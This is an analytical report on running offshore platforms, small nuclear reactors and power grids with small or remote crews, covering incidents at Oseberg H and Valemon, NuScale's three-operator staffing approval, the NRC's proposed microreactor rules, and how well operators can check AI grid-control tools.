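If Valemon's team of 17 works 12-hour shifts for two weeks in every six and leaves the platform empty for the other four, it works about 25,000 hours a year, a third of what a permanent crew of the same size would work. A type 3 platform, which is much simpler, needs fewer than 500 hours a year, a further cut of 98 per cent. Even if each hour there were ten times as dangerous as an hour on Valemon, its workers would face only a fifth of Valemon's total risk.

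The comparison makes simple platforms look somewhat better than they are because it leaves out travel and the crew of the visiting vessel. Oseberg H can also do without processing equipment only because Oseberg B, which has a crew nearby, processes its output, so some of the work and danger has moved to another platform.

Simple platforms also seem to run more reliably. Nielsen reports that types 2 and 3 were available for production 95 to 99.5 per cent of the time, a loss of two to 18 days a year, and that the more complicated types did worse. Diesel engines and hydraulic systems were common causes of lost production. This suggests that simple platforms are more reliable because they have less equipment that can fail, not because they are better supervised. But the detailed figures are decades old and come from three years of operation on three Danish platforms, each with only one to three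 wells. None covers the three Norwegian platforms.

Nielsen also found no reports from Denmark's unmanned platforms of injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the 12 Danish platforms of types 1 and 2 would need at most about 48,000 hours of maintenance a year between them. At one such injury per million working hours, the 12 would probably go ten years without one, even if they were no safer per hour than anywhere else.

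### Stuck on Oseberg H

Eighteen people were working on Oseberg H on 30 May 2025 when a hydraulic hose burst on the gangway to their vessel. The gangway was their main escape route, and it was designed to lock in position if it lost pressure. This would normally be safe, but the crew had to lift this gangway over sturdy railings to release it, and they couldn't do that once it had locked. As the vessel moved, the gangway scraped against the platform and gave off sparks. Havtil investigated the incident.

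The emergency controls did not help because they used the same hoses. When the field centre did not answer radio calls, the manager on the vessel reached it through a Teams call. The field centre shut down the platform and released its pressure 15 minutes after the hose burst. The vessel's crew eventually freed the gangway by raising its base and shifting the ship's ballast. A helicopter had lifted everyone off by 15:50, more than two hours after the failure. Nobody was hurt. Production stopped for 21 hours, or about 0.24 per cent of a year.

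The remote shutdown worked well, but supervision from the control room could not have freed the gangway. Equinor had not assessed what would happen if the gangway lost pressure while connected. It had requested the removal of the railings in 2024, but they were still there. Some people aboard had no radio, although company rules required everyone to have one. Nobody had practised for the loss of the gangway.

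Another hose failed on 28 October, with three people aboard. This time the vessel's crew freed the gangway in 13 minutes because they knew what to do, but the helicopter did not pick up the three people until nearly two hours after the failure. Equinor had held no drill between the two incidents. Offshore Energy's *Norway* reports that the regulator thought an earlier walkway incident, in 2018 at Tambar, another normally unmanned platform, could have become a major accident. Fewer visits mean fewer such incidents, but crews get less practice in handling them.

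### Slow repairs at Valemon

Havtil's *Tilsyn med Valemon* (2026) is probably the best public account of how a remotely controlled platform ages. Equinor rated Valemon's condition as relatively good. But the staff who follow it up also cover other platforms and spend less time on Valemon than on those, and several said it was harder to visit.

Small faults had lasted for years. The alarm texts mixed Norwegian and English, which a review had pointed out in 2016. Equinor had not corrected the screens after the removal of Heimdal, a platform that once received Valemon's gas. Blocks on safety functions connected with Heimdal had been active since 2023. Equinor and its supplier Honeywell lacked the staff to update some automatic sequences, so operators had to work around them. A low-pressure shutdown on the water injection system had been bypassed for several years, and no one had assessed whether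 the platform still needed it.

Some of these faults could have happened in any control room. Too many alarms stayed active at Valemon, for example, but similar problems found in earlier audits led Havtil to audit most Norwegian control rooms in 2021. Distance may still have made the faults worse, because the engineers who could fix them did not have to work with them.

The fire-water valves show how much work a complicated platform creates for visiting crews. Four of the nine failed a test in November 2025. Equinor replaced parts in all nine, which then passed, but two failed again in February. The company now tests them every six weeks, when the crew arrives, instead of every six months. A hidden fault that appears at a random time goes unnoticed for half the test interval on average, so this cuts the average delay from three months to three weeks. A platform visited once a year could not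 follow that schedule, which is a good reason to build it without such valves.

When nobody is aboard, a slow repair mainly endangers the platform and the sea around it. *Evaluation of Safety Systems at an Unmanned Production Platform*, a thesis on a concept that Aker BP helped to develop, found little risk to people and more scope for reducing the risk to property and the environment. Equinor has decided not to repair some weakened safety barriers on the Valemon platform because it plans to close it in 2028 or 2029. That decision is easier to defend when a platform is usually empty, but people still visit Valemon every six weeks, and Equinor has also presented options for running it until 2033 or 2034.

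A risk analysis may most easily overlook the people who make the shortest visits. Valemon's 2014 analysis assumed that everyone worked the normal rotation of two weeks aboard and four at home. It therefore gave no risk figure for the team of five who fly over from Kvitebjørn for short jobs, although helicopter flights are a typical source of risk.

### One room, several installations

In 2018 Hepsø set out the questions Equinor needed to answer before one room could control several platforms. Could operators confuse two platforms under time pressure? How much capacity should the room have for a disturbance that affects several platforms at once? Could someone who had never been aboard a platform solve a complicated problem on it?

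Hywind Tampen, the 11-turbine wind farm that Valemon's operators also watch, has its own screens and alarm system, which a different part of Equinor looks after. The operators found some of its alarm texts unclear but had no part in improving them. Havtil also found that nobody had counted the wind farm's alarms together with Valemon's, so the company did not know the total alarm load on its operators. Without that figure, it can't judge how many alarms they could handle in a disturbance that affects both sites.

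Equinor planned for the loss of contact with field staff. Gjertsen listed trust, common understanding and familiarity with the platform among the concerns, and described a video link that would stay on whenever people were aboard. One of the seven control room shifts would also take a turn offshore. This should help operators picture what a colleague is describing over the radio, but it would expose a few more people to danger. Offshore turns would be much harder to arrange for a room that controls many platforms.

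### Yggdrasil

Aker BP plans to start production in 2027 at Yggdrasil, a group of fields with 55 wells and three platforms. Munin will be unmanned and Hugin B normally unmanned. Hugin A will have a crew for the first few years, but the company hopes to leave it empty after that for four weeks out of every six. Two operators in Stavanger will eventually run the whole area and deal with any faults and accidents.

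They will rely on about 1,800 automated sequences, mostly for operating wells. An operator starts a sequence, and the control system carries out the steps. Havtil (2026) found that Aker BP had tested individual sequences in a simulator but had not tested how operators would cope with several running at once. The company wanted each sequence to be short, easy to understand and able to return the plant to a safe state. These requirements are sensible, but Aker BP had mostly explained them to the auditors orally and had no formal criteria for checking them.

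In a 2025 workload analysis, Aker BP warned that operators might face heavy mental demands and conflicting tasks. The company assumed that the new digital tools would work as intended, so the real workload could be higher. It had already built the control room and decided on the staffing. It planned to repeat CRIOP, a control room review method from the research institute SINTEF, only once the platforms were running. By then, adding a desk or a third operator would be much more expensive.

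The room puts support staff close to the operators, which could replace some of the informal help operators would get offshore. But Aker BP had no criteria for when to involve these colleagues. The auditors could also clearly hear conversations from the neighbouring work areas. The partition wasn't soundproof, and nobody had studied the noise.

Munin will use the same kind of gangway access as Oseberg H. Havtil's *Aker BP* (2026) lists six breaches of the rules, which Aker BP can still correct before production starts. The company had set a wind limit for keeping the vessel connected, but no limits for waves or currents. If the gangway fails, people can slide down a chute to life rafts, but nobody had yet tested whether the vessel's small boats could tow full rafts clear of the platform. It was also unclear whether the bridge officers had enough training in releasing the gangway in an emergency.

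As Havtil describes them, Yggdrasil's sequences are closer to the scripts that run routine satellite passes than to AI that learns and makes its own decisions. ABS, which sets technical standards for ships and platforms, takes a similarly cautious approach in *Reduced Manning on Offshore Facilities*. Its scheme lets machines monitor and analyse an unmanned platform but leaves decisions and actions to people working remotely. Companies are automating more of the physical work in areas such as drilling. In February, Havtil (2026) issued an order to the oil company Vår Energi over how it assesses the risks of automated drilling and qualifies the technology for use.

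Yggdrasil will also test how far remote platforms can do without a permanently crewed platform nearby. Valemon can call on the crew at Kvitebjørn, and Oseberg H can call on the crew at the field centre. If Hugin A stands empty for four weeks in six, the two operators in Stavanger will have no permanent crew on any of Yggdrasil's platforms to send for urgent repairs.

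## Reducing the crew of a nuclear control room

Aker BP settled the size of Yggdrasil's crew before it had fully tested the workload, but an American reactor company must test the workload first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors and their operators, sets a minimum crew size, and a company that wants a smaller crew must show that it would be safe. NuScale Power has done this twice for the same control room, first with six operators and then with three.

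### Twelve reactors in one room

NuScale's plant has up to 12 small reactors, all run from one control room. Each produced 50 megawatts in the design the company tested. The NRC's staffing rules cover at most two reactors per control room and require a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, which would mean up to 12 operators. NuScale proposed six operators in 2015. NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021), published together with the NRC's evaluation, argues for three. At 5.4 people per post, three posts need about 16 licensed operators on the payroll, and six need about 32.

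So few people might be enough mainly because of how the reactors are designed. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still has to be cooled. NuScale's modules have passive safety systems that cool them without help from the operators. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Factors Engineering*, nobody needs to act for 72 hours after any accident the plant is designed to withstand (a "design-basis event"). Routine work is also highly automated.

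In rarer accidents, where several safety systems fail, only two human actions matter much, and one operator can carry out either from the control room. In the worst case, an operator has about 90 minutes to add water and prevent damage to the reactor core. That margin is generous, since Swain and Guttmann estimate that a full crew has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of still lacking a correct diagnosis after 60 minutes.

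### How to test a crew size

NuScale began with a task analysis. Its engineers listed the operators' tasks, worked out the knowledge and time each required, and assigned each task to a post. This gave a first estimate of the crew needed, which the company then tested on a control room simulator.

The test scenarios have to be the ones most likely to overload the crew. NuScale chose three themes: a rare accident that requires one of the important human actions, a disturbance that affects several modules at once, and a widespread failure of automation. For the automation failure, its engineers used the loss of all the plant's ordinary digital controls because this case covers many smaller failures, although they did not think it could happen. They added other events and unrelated chores, since a real crew has to deal with interruptions. For the three-person trials, a computer picked the first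 set of demanding tasks at random. The designers also aimed to include 70 per cent of the operating conditions listed in the NRC's guidance.

Two crews work through each scenario separately while observers time their tasks. At set points, the operators answer questions about the state of the plant to test their situation awareness. They also rate their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. To pass, a crew must complete the required tasks within their time limits and meet the other criteria for the scenario. In 2016, those other criteria included both a minimum and a maximum workload.

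The NRC gives the most weight to whether the crew completes its tasks. It also considers workload, because a crew that is barely coping has no capacity to handle another problem, and situation awareness, because a crew that misunderstands the plant's condition may do the wrong thing.

### Six operators, then three

| | August 2016 | May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | Shift manager, supervisor, technical adviser, three reactor operators | Combined manager and supervisor, two reactor operators |
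| Trials | Two crews, three scenarios each | Two crews, three new scenarios each |
| Timed tasks | All completed in time | All completed in time |
| Average situation awareness | 93% | 97% |
| Workload | Within the set limits | Averages of 10 to 28, one peak of 80 |

All the participants in 2016 had been licensed operators at other nuclear plants and had since worked on NuScale's design. The three-person crews took part in a later test of the whole control room. They had 260 hours of classroom training and 120 hours on the simulator, then received another 34 hours before the trials.

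The three 2019 scenarios were severe. In one, a module leaked coolant and the simulator made the operators' remedies fail, so they could not prevent core damage. Another combined a serious accident on one module with trouble on a second. In the third, a single event affected every module, and the crew had to shut them all down by hand, though without time pressure.

The crews finished every task except an administrative one with no time limit, which one crew set aside to deal with a fault. The highest workload rating was a supervisor's score for frustration in the no-win scenario. Both supervisors called that scenario very stressful, while the two reactor operators had little to do at the time.

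A practice session before the 2019 trials is more informative about crew size than the trials themselves. NuScale gave the three-person crews the same scenarios that six-person crews had faced in 2016. Like the larger crews, they finished every timed task within the time available. Their average situation awareness was also the same, at 93 per cent, and their workload was similar. If half the crew can do the same work without feeling busier, the other three people probably had little to do in those scenarios.

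The comparison was imperfect because the participants were different and NuScale had improved the simulator in the meantime. The 2016 crews had only basic training on the new plant, so the later crews' better training may have hidden some of the drawbacks of a smaller crew. NuScale had also published the old scenarios internally and had no safeguard against participants reading them, although both the company and the NRC thought it unlikely that anyone had.

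### What two crews can show

Two crews are a very small sample. If one crew in four were unable to cope with these scenarios, two crews picked at random would still both pass 56 per cent of the time. NuScale would need eleven crews to pass without a failure to rule out such a failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. The time margins make the results stronger than the number of passes alone, because crews that finished early could be slower another time and still pass. But the trials are much better at showing that a crew size is clearly too small than at measuring how often an adequate one would fail.

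The trials tested for overload in crews who were expecting trouble, but on most shifts the problem would be boredom. Even in scenarios that NuScale had designed to be hard, one of the two reactor operators had an average workload of 13 out of 100. The trials cannot show how closely that operator would watch 12 reactors running normally at four in the morning after a year without a fault.

All three operators were in the control room throughout each trial. Under the staffing plan, one of them may be elsewhere on the site, and a crew may run one person short for up to two hours if somebody is unexpectedly absent. The NRC asked NuScale about this and accepted that two people could carry out either of the important actions, and that paperwork and some emergency notifications could wait for the third operator. This argument from the design is reasonable, but nobody tested it with a crew of two.

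The trials also left out staff outside the control room, who NuScale assumed would direct refuelling, manage maintenance work, fight fires and contact outside agencies in an emergency. These jobs can affect safety. In the company's risk analysis for when a module is shut down or at low power, the main cause of core damage is dropping a module while moving it by crane. The crane has its own controls, so the control room trials did not test that risk.

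### Why the regulator agreed

In May 2021 the NRC approved the plan on condition that the design keeps the features that make operators less important. No design-basis event may require operator action, and one person must be able to carry out both important actions from the control room. The displays must link alarms and safety functions directly to the right procedures. NuScale argued that, with these features, adding operators would not improve the chance of completing the important actions.

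The conditions matter because designs change. NuScale was already planning to raise each module's output from 50 to 60 megawatts, and the NRC did not know how this would affect the operators' work. If a new version of the plant fails to meet the conditions, its owner must reassess the staffing. An owner whose plant meets them must still apply for its own exemption from the ordinary staffing rules.

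The approval also removed the shift technical adviser, a post the NRC created after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The adviser has an engineering education and, in an emergency, gives the supervisor an independent view of what is happening. NuScale reviewed the adviser's tasks and found 27 that still mattered. The supervisor was already responsible for 17 of them, eight concerned the emergency plan, and two were routine notifications that could wait.

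NuScale concluded that giving the 17 shared tasks to the supervisor alone would add almost no work. This is true, but the duplication meant that a second person might notice what the supervisor had missed. The plan gives that role to a reactor operator who also holds a senior licence. In the trials, this operator had time to advise the supervisor, but someone operating the plant is less independent than an adviser who only assesses it. The NRC did not accept that better operator training alone justified removing the adviser's post. It also relied on the improved displays and the slow pace of accidents, which would give the crew time to phone an engineer.

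The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) supported the plan but called it a major departure from decades of practice that could set "a strong precedent". The committee, which gives the NRC independent technical advice, wanted an extra engineer with the crew during the first start-up, until the plant had experience of running several modules. It also worried that operators would become over-confident in the computer interface, so it recommended drills in which the interface fails completely and others in which it fails partly, in more confusing ways.

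Partial failures are the harder test because operators know they have lost their information when a screen goes blank, but they may not notice one wrong reading among hundreds of correct ones. NuScale had included automation failures in its scenarios, but the committee was right to ask for more, since three people may be watching 12 reactors through the same interface.

### A general licence for operators

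NuScale had to argue for an exception to the rules, but newer rules make small crews part of the normal licensing process. In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a final rule for advanced reactors, which introduced the "generally licensed reactor operator". A general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions, so these operators don't have to apply individually and be evaluated by the NRC, as ordinary reactor operators do.

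The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposed a similar arrangement in May for very small reactors. These range from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, and companies hope to mass-produce them for places such as remote communities and military bases. An executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule, known as Part 57.

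To qualify for Part 57, a company must show that an accident would expose a member of the public to no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts). The reactor may also contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium. The proposal calls a plant "operator-dependent" if people must act to keep the dose below 1 rem, and its operators would need personal licences. If the dose stays below 1 rem without any operator action, the plant is "operator-independent" and can use generally licensed operators.

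These operators would face fewer outside checks. The company would train them, examine them using methods approved by the NRC, and send the NRC a list of their names once a year. They would not need the medical examination that other operators must pass. The company could train them without a full simulator of the plant if it met the requirements another way.

Under the proposal, each company would set the number of operators per reactor in a staffing plan, support the plan with human-factors analyses and get the NRC's approval. The plan would become part of the plant's licence, so the company could not quietly reduce the crew later. But the NRC does not say in its explanation of the staffing requirement how many crews or scenarios a company has to test. A plan for one operator and twenty reactors could rest on much less evidence than NuScale's, unless the NRC insists on more.

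### Operating a reactor from elsewhere

Part 57 would also allow for remote operation. The NRC's rules on fatigue and drug testing would cover people who run a reactor from a remote control station. The proposal also provides for sites with no staff. If such a site uses more highly enriched fuel, its owner would have to inventory the fuel at least every six months instead of every twelve.

Existing rules do not let a reactor change its output automatically in response to outside signals, such as instructions from a grid company. The proposal would allow this closed-loop control if automatic controls or protective systems keep the reactor safe, or if a qualified person watches continuously and can intervene at once. Every plant would still have to give its operators a way to shut the reactor down immediately.

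The NRC recognises that members of a very small, close and isolated team may be reluctant to challenge one another over unsafe practices, and can more easily predict when a random drug test is coming. It proposes combining workers from several companies into one testing pool, and suggests that people outside the team could observe its behaviour by video. But the owner of an operator-independent plant could write its own fitness-for-duty programme instead of following the NRC's, so these protections might not cover some of the smallest crews.

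The NRC argues that its existing staffing rules suit large reactors and would make little sense for a small one that needs nobody to keep it safe. The NuScale approval followed the same logic. Like an offshore platform, a microreactor that shuts down and cools itself has a safe state, so losing contact with its operator should not endanger anyone. If the safety analysis is correct, a second operator would add very little to safety.

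However, the definition of an operator-independent plant covers only the actions that people must take, so a plant could meet it and still be vulnerable to their mistakes. The proposal addresses such mistakes partly through control room design. If a credible error by an operator or maintenance worker could push the dose above 1 rem, the company would have to design the controls to a higher human-factors standard.

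The proposal is also slightly inconsistent about what it expects of these operators. The NRC would not require them to have a medical examination, because it does not expect them to play any part in keeping the public safe. Yet it would let them depart from the conditions of the plant's licence in an emergency, because it "cannot predict every possible scenario", and the operators' judgement would matter most in the scenarios it had not predicted.

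### The states' objections

On 15 June 2026 the attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia asked the NRC to revise the proposal. In their letter, *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), they accept that new kinds of reactor need new licensing rules, but object that the NRC would let companies choose too many of their own standards for largely untested designs, including standards for operators' qualifications. No microreactor was operating commercially in the United States when they wrote.

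Much of the letter concerns the 1 rem criterion, which also determines whether a plant counts as operator-independent. If the calculated dose is wrong, the company may have hired operators with too little training and too few outside checks for the plant they are running.

The state attorneys general point out that 1 rem is ten times the annual limit for members of the public and the level at which the Environmental Protection Agency recommends starting to evacuate or shelter people. The comparison with the annual limit is fairly weak, since that limit applies to normal operation and the NRC says the criterion is a tool for judging designs, not an acceptable dose. The evacuation threshold is more relevant because the proposal would abolish fixed emergency planning zones around these reactors, so a dose only slightly above the calculated one could call for evacuation or sheltering that nobody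 had planned.

They also object that the NRC took the criterion from its rules for research reactors. The most common type of university reactor typically holds 12 to 25 kilograms of uranium, and the proposed limit of 10 tonnes is at least 400 times that. Research reactors also have decades of operating experience, which microreactors lack.

Their most serious objection for staffing is that a company could choose how to calculate the dose, assuming either the worst release imaginable, however unlikely, or only the worst it considers credible. The NRC acknowledges that two identical reactors could therefore end up with different site boundaries and safety classifications. They could presumably also end up in different operator classes, so that only one needed personally licensed operators. The NRC could prevent this by requiring every company that claims to be operator-independent to use the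 more cautious method.

Mass production adds a risk, because a design defect could quickly end up in reactors across the country. NuScale tested its crew on an event that affected all 12 modules. A company that wants one person to oversee reactors at 20 sites should have to pass a similar test, with every reactor needing attention at once and some communication links down.

If a site has no staff, the first people to arrive in an emergency will probably be local firefighters or police. The letter warns that many communities have little experience of radiation emergencies, and that the proposal requires companies to make arrangements with local responders but does not specify what training or equipment those responders need. A company that saves money by leaving a site empty may therefore pass some of the emergency work to a volunteer fire brigade. The NRC estimates that the rule would save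 the industry and the agency $3.8 billion to $11.8 billion, depending on how it discounts future savings. The attorneys general complain that the NRC did not estimate the costs to the states.

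## AI for grid control and what it assumes about operators

Developers of AI for power grids rarely say how many people their software needs, whereas NuScale had to show its regulator that three people could run twelve reactors. Most describe an operator who reads the software's advice and makes the final decision, but they say much less about how long this takes or how the operator would notice bad advice.

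### Plans for tomorrow's grid

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has a tool called GridOptions that looks for ways to relieve overloaded lines by rearranging substations. A substation's lines meet at long conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two, which reroutes power and may move some of it off the overloaded line. This costs almost nothing, whereas TenneT has to pay power stations to change their output. But even a few substations can be arranged in more ways than an operator could try.

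*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the first version of the software, which covers nine substations. In the evening, the software uses the next day's forecasts and a simplified calculation to test the permitted grid arrangements, including what happens if any one line fails. It keeps arrangements that stay within the limits for a long time and links them into plans for the whole day. Some plans leave more room on the lines and others need less switching, so the software picks 20 to 30 that differ from one another. It then recalculates these with the power-flow program that TenneT already uses in operations. The operator compares the results and chooses a plan.

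Relatively simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent and did clearly better than the plans operators usually considered. These are the developers' own early results and do not yet cover many days.

TenneT's first deployment tested a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast instead of giving operators new plans every evening. The full calculation could take too long, and a fresh set every day could overload operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. The developers update the list perhaps once a month, after going through the new plans with the operators. Newer methods can find all the best trade-offs for a highly congested Dutch day in under three minutes, but operators still need as long as before to understand the plans.

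*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a control-room test with all eight of the tool's users, who are senior operators. It describes a cycle of 20 steps. The operator chooses the forecast data, finds the hours when the normal arrangement would overload something, and looks up which lines are affected and by how much. The operator brings up the alternatives only after this, then compares them, checks the best one in detail and opens a drawing of the switches to change.

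Everyone completed the test tasks, though two operators needed help fairly often. Trust in AI averaged 69 out of 100. The three operators who rated their workload put it at almost nothing, but the researchers had chosen two of them for doing so well in the first round, and the operators were under no pressure. Most importantly, nobody tested what operators would do if the tool gave poor advice. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing of the switches because they already knew the plan. This is a benefit of the shortlist, but it also removes a chance to spot a mistake.

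A grid-control tool can give poor advice even when its calculation is sound. Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues (2025) point out that such tools may miss operators' preferences and constraints that nobody has put in the model. Their method offers several different grid arrangements and uses an expert's feedback to improve the next set. They tested it on standard networks of 57 and 118 nodes, which are much smaller than a national grid.

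### Balancing without approval

Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss high-voltage grid, has to buy balancing energy from power stations and other suppliers when generation and consumption don't match. Its software, the Optimizer, predicts how much balancing energy the grid will soon need, chooses the cheapest offers and activates them. This closed-loop control has been part of normal operations since the first half of 2025.

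At first, the Optimizer gave recommendations. Steiner reports in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that operators hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. They were also sceptical after decades of activating balancing energy themselves. Swissgrid brought in interns to help in the control room, which increased the tool's use until the automatic version was ready. Operators now regularly check and categorise the results.

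Good advice can go unused if operators don't have time to judge it. For example, if a tool makes a recommendation every five minutes and an operator needs two minutes to judge each one, the tool takes up 24 minutes of every hour. An operator who is already busy for half the hour would then be busy 90 per cent of the time. A difficult day would leave even less time, so the operator would probably stop consulting the tool when it would be most useful.

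Steiner, a communication manager at Swissgrid, gives no figures for savings, errors or the number of activations. The case is still important because it shows a grid company removing the approval step after operators found it too slow. Removing it is also fairly low-risk in balancing. If the software buys somewhat too much or too little, the automatic regulators beneath it can correct the difference, so most mistakes should cost money before they endanger the grid. The regulators cannot correct a wrong switching action in this way.

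### Assistants that run the calculations

Language models are poor substitutes for a power-flow program, so most developers have the model call one. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) set out guidelines for an operator's assistant before language models could do much of its work.

GridMind, a current prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, answers users' questions about a power network, such as which single failures would be most serious. The model interprets the question, checks whether it already has a solution for the network, and calls a conventional program to simulate the failures. It then checks that the calculation succeeded and writes an answer using the program's figures. GridMind does not send commands to the grid.

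Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) tested GridMind with six language models. All six found the cheapest safe pattern of generation for a standard network of 118 nodes. Five models picked the same five lines as the most critical and reported a worst overload of 137 per cent. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, picked one different line and reported 165 per cent.

Jin and colleagues could not say which answer was right because they had no reference solution. But the two lists shared four power lines. If the program gave the same result for the same failure, the higher figure must have come from the line that only GPT-5 Mini included. The five models that agreed would then have missed the worst case, and an operator who took their agreement as confirmation would have been wrong. Conventional software could have settled the question by testing all 186 lines and transformers in the network and sorting the results.

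A model that copies the program's output accurately will also copy any bad figures in it. In one sample session, GridMind reported 4,242 megawatts of demand but only 3,868 megawatts of generation, a gap of about 9 per cent that a real grid could not sustain. An automatic check had still given the solution 7.2 out of 10. The model's response noted the gap and listed several possible explanations, such as a mismatch in how the program reported demand. An engineer doing a study could follow these up, but an operator with an overloaded line probably could not. Current models are considerably better than those of 2025, but they still depend on the program and data behind them.

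The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies, designed a more ambitious assistant called eGridGPT. As NREL describes it, the operator asks a question while live data arrives from the grid. The model suggests actions, and a digital twin (a simulation of the real network) tests them. The operator can add complications, such as a failed communications link. The software removes options that would cause serious disruption and shows the operator the rest.

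NREL leaves the final decision to a person because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions. These are good reasons to make someone responsible, but they do not show that this person can judge the suggestions well. The first test was much narrower than the design. The AI model made no control decisions and matched equipment names across two versions of a grid model, which is tedious but necessary engineering work.

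RTE, the French grid company, is connecting language models to the simulator it uses for its own studies. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a planning agent that breaks a request into steps. An expert approves the plan, other agents run the simulations, and the expert checks the results before a new round begins. In early tests the system completed a what-if analysis on full-size French grids, but RTE has not yet measured how often it succeeds and does not use it in operations.

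In 2025 the California grid operator began a similar but narrower pilot, using software from OATI to read outage reports that its engineers used to search by hand for important words. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* lists human operators' final authority as a feature of every deployment that a panel of users discussed. OATI sells such software, so the claim is partly marketing, but it matches how the research laboratories describe their own assistants.

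### Agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions in a simulator, receives a score, and gradually learns to favour those that score well. RTE has promoted this method since 2019 through a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, or L2RPN.

In the competitions, each agent runs a simulated grid in steps of five minutes. If a line reaches 105 per cent of its limit, for example, the agent can simulate a few remedies, such as splitting a substation or changing a power station's output, and apply the one that leaves the most spare capacity on the lines. At the next step it receives the new state of the grid and chooses again. The run ends if the grid collapses. In 2020 the organisers added an opponent that disconnected lines without warning, and even the winning agent could not keep the grid running through every test week.

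A later competition required agents to warn a human in advance when they were not confident. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say the purpose was to keep the operator in the loop when the AI fails. The organisers scored the warnings automatically, and no real operator had to take over, so the competition could not show whether the warnings came early enough for a person who had been doing something else to take control.

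HADREC, a project led by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, applies reinforcement learning to fast-developing grid emergencies. After a short circuit, thousands of air-conditioner motors may stall and hold down the voltage. Disconnecting some customers lets it recover. Conventional relays do this by fixed rules, while a trained agent can read the voltages every tenth of a second and choose where to disconnect customers and how many. In simulations, the agents did better than fixed-rule relays. But the voltage may have to be nearly normal again within a second and a half, so no operator could judge such a decision before it took effect.

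The US Department of Energy wants much more of this work. Its Genesis Mission, a programme that began in November 2025 to speed up research with AI, includes expanding the power grid among its first 26 challenges. The department's laboratories have already built several of the assistants and agents described here.

Few of these systems have reached operators so far. GridOptions advises operators in the Netherlands, and the Optimizer acts by itself in Switzerland. Britain's grid operator, NESO, reviewed tools that reconfigure the network and found the trials promising, but still confined to test environments or limited support in control rooms. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, from Delft University of Technology, also describes the first deployed AI tools as only assisting operators. That is still true of tools that reconfigure the network, but no longer of balancing tools.

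### Five questions about the operator

The same five questions show how much each proposal leaves for the operating company to work out.

| System | Time to decide | Decisions to judge | Independent check | Manual practice | Crew size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | An evening | About one plan a day | TenneT's usual power-flow program | Not discussed, but operators still find the problem themselves | Not stated |
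| Optimizer | None before it acts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GridMind | Not stated | Not stated | Figures traceable to a conventional program | Not stated | Not stated |
| eGridGPT | Not stated | Not stated | Digital twin, with scenarios the operator can add | Not stated | Not stated, but assumes colleagues |
| RTE's agents | No fixed deadline | The plan and each round of results | Scripts an engineer can rerun | Simulation for trainees | Not stated |
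| L2RPN agents | Five minutes per step | Up to 12 an hour | None during a run | No operator | No operator |
| HADREC | Under two seconds | None possible | Tests beforehand | No operator role in the decision | No operator role in the decision |

GridOptions gives its users the most time, and its good results depend partly on that. TenneT's developers would like to offer it closer to real time, when users would have to work through the same 20 steps while handling alarms and phone calls. GridMind took between 25 and 93 seconds to find the critical lines, depending on the language model. That is quick for a study, but in the earlier example of an overloaded line, the slowest answer would take about a sixth of the nine minutes available for diagnosis and decision, and a follow-up question would take more.

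An agent that acts every five minutes makes 12 decisions an hour. If an operator needed six minutes to judge each one, an hour's decisions would take 72 minutes, so a lone operator could not approve them all even with no other work. In practice, many competition agents did nothing until a line came close to its limit. Such agents would make few decisions on a quiet night and many during a storm, when a small crew has the least time to review them. A company would therefore need to know how many decisions to expect in the busiest hour, and none of the documents on deployed tools gives that number.

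Operators need a way to detect the AI's errors without relying on the AI. GridOptions meets this need fairly well because it recalculates its plans with the full power-flow program, which should expose errors from the simplified method. But both calculations use the same forecast. Viebahn and colleagues accept that such forecasts are usually flawed and suggest testing the plans later against live data.

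eGridGPT's digital twin has the same weakness. In the Czech blackout, for example, a model and a twin that both relied on the failed power station's closed breaker could have agreed on a useless remedy. The dispatchers' phone call to the owner was a slow check but a truly independent one. The twin also decides which options the operator never sees. Showing the rejected options on request, with the reason for each, would let an experienced operator notice when the simulation had thrown out a good one.

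RTE's system can export its work as a script that runs without the language model. An engineer can use the script to reproduce a result exactly and see which assumptions went into it. This is a very good check for a study that takes days, but few operators would have time to read a script during an emergency.

The developers say very little about operators' manual skill. GridOptions users still get some practice, though not by design, because they diagnose the congestion before they look at remedies. Swissgrid's operators had decades of experience when the Optimizer took over, but Steiner does not say how often they still activate balancing energy themselves. In ten years, some of their successors may never have activated it manually on a difficult day.

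Picault and Goubet come closest to addressing the problem. They note that experienced operators have little time to teach newcomers, and hope an assistant could help trainees explore how the grid behaves without first mastering every simulator. A trainee could see many more faults this way. But if the assistant always chooses which cases to run, the trainee may not learn to choose them, so in some exercises trainees should choose the cases themselves.

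None of these documents states a minimum crew size, and none reports a test in which a crew of a given size handled several faults with the AI working and then without it. Some still assume that an operator works with other operators. NREL describes North American operators who pass an exam, train on their own network and reach decisions by consensus. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) lists weighing other operators' recommendations and agreeing on what to do among the steps of a normal decision.

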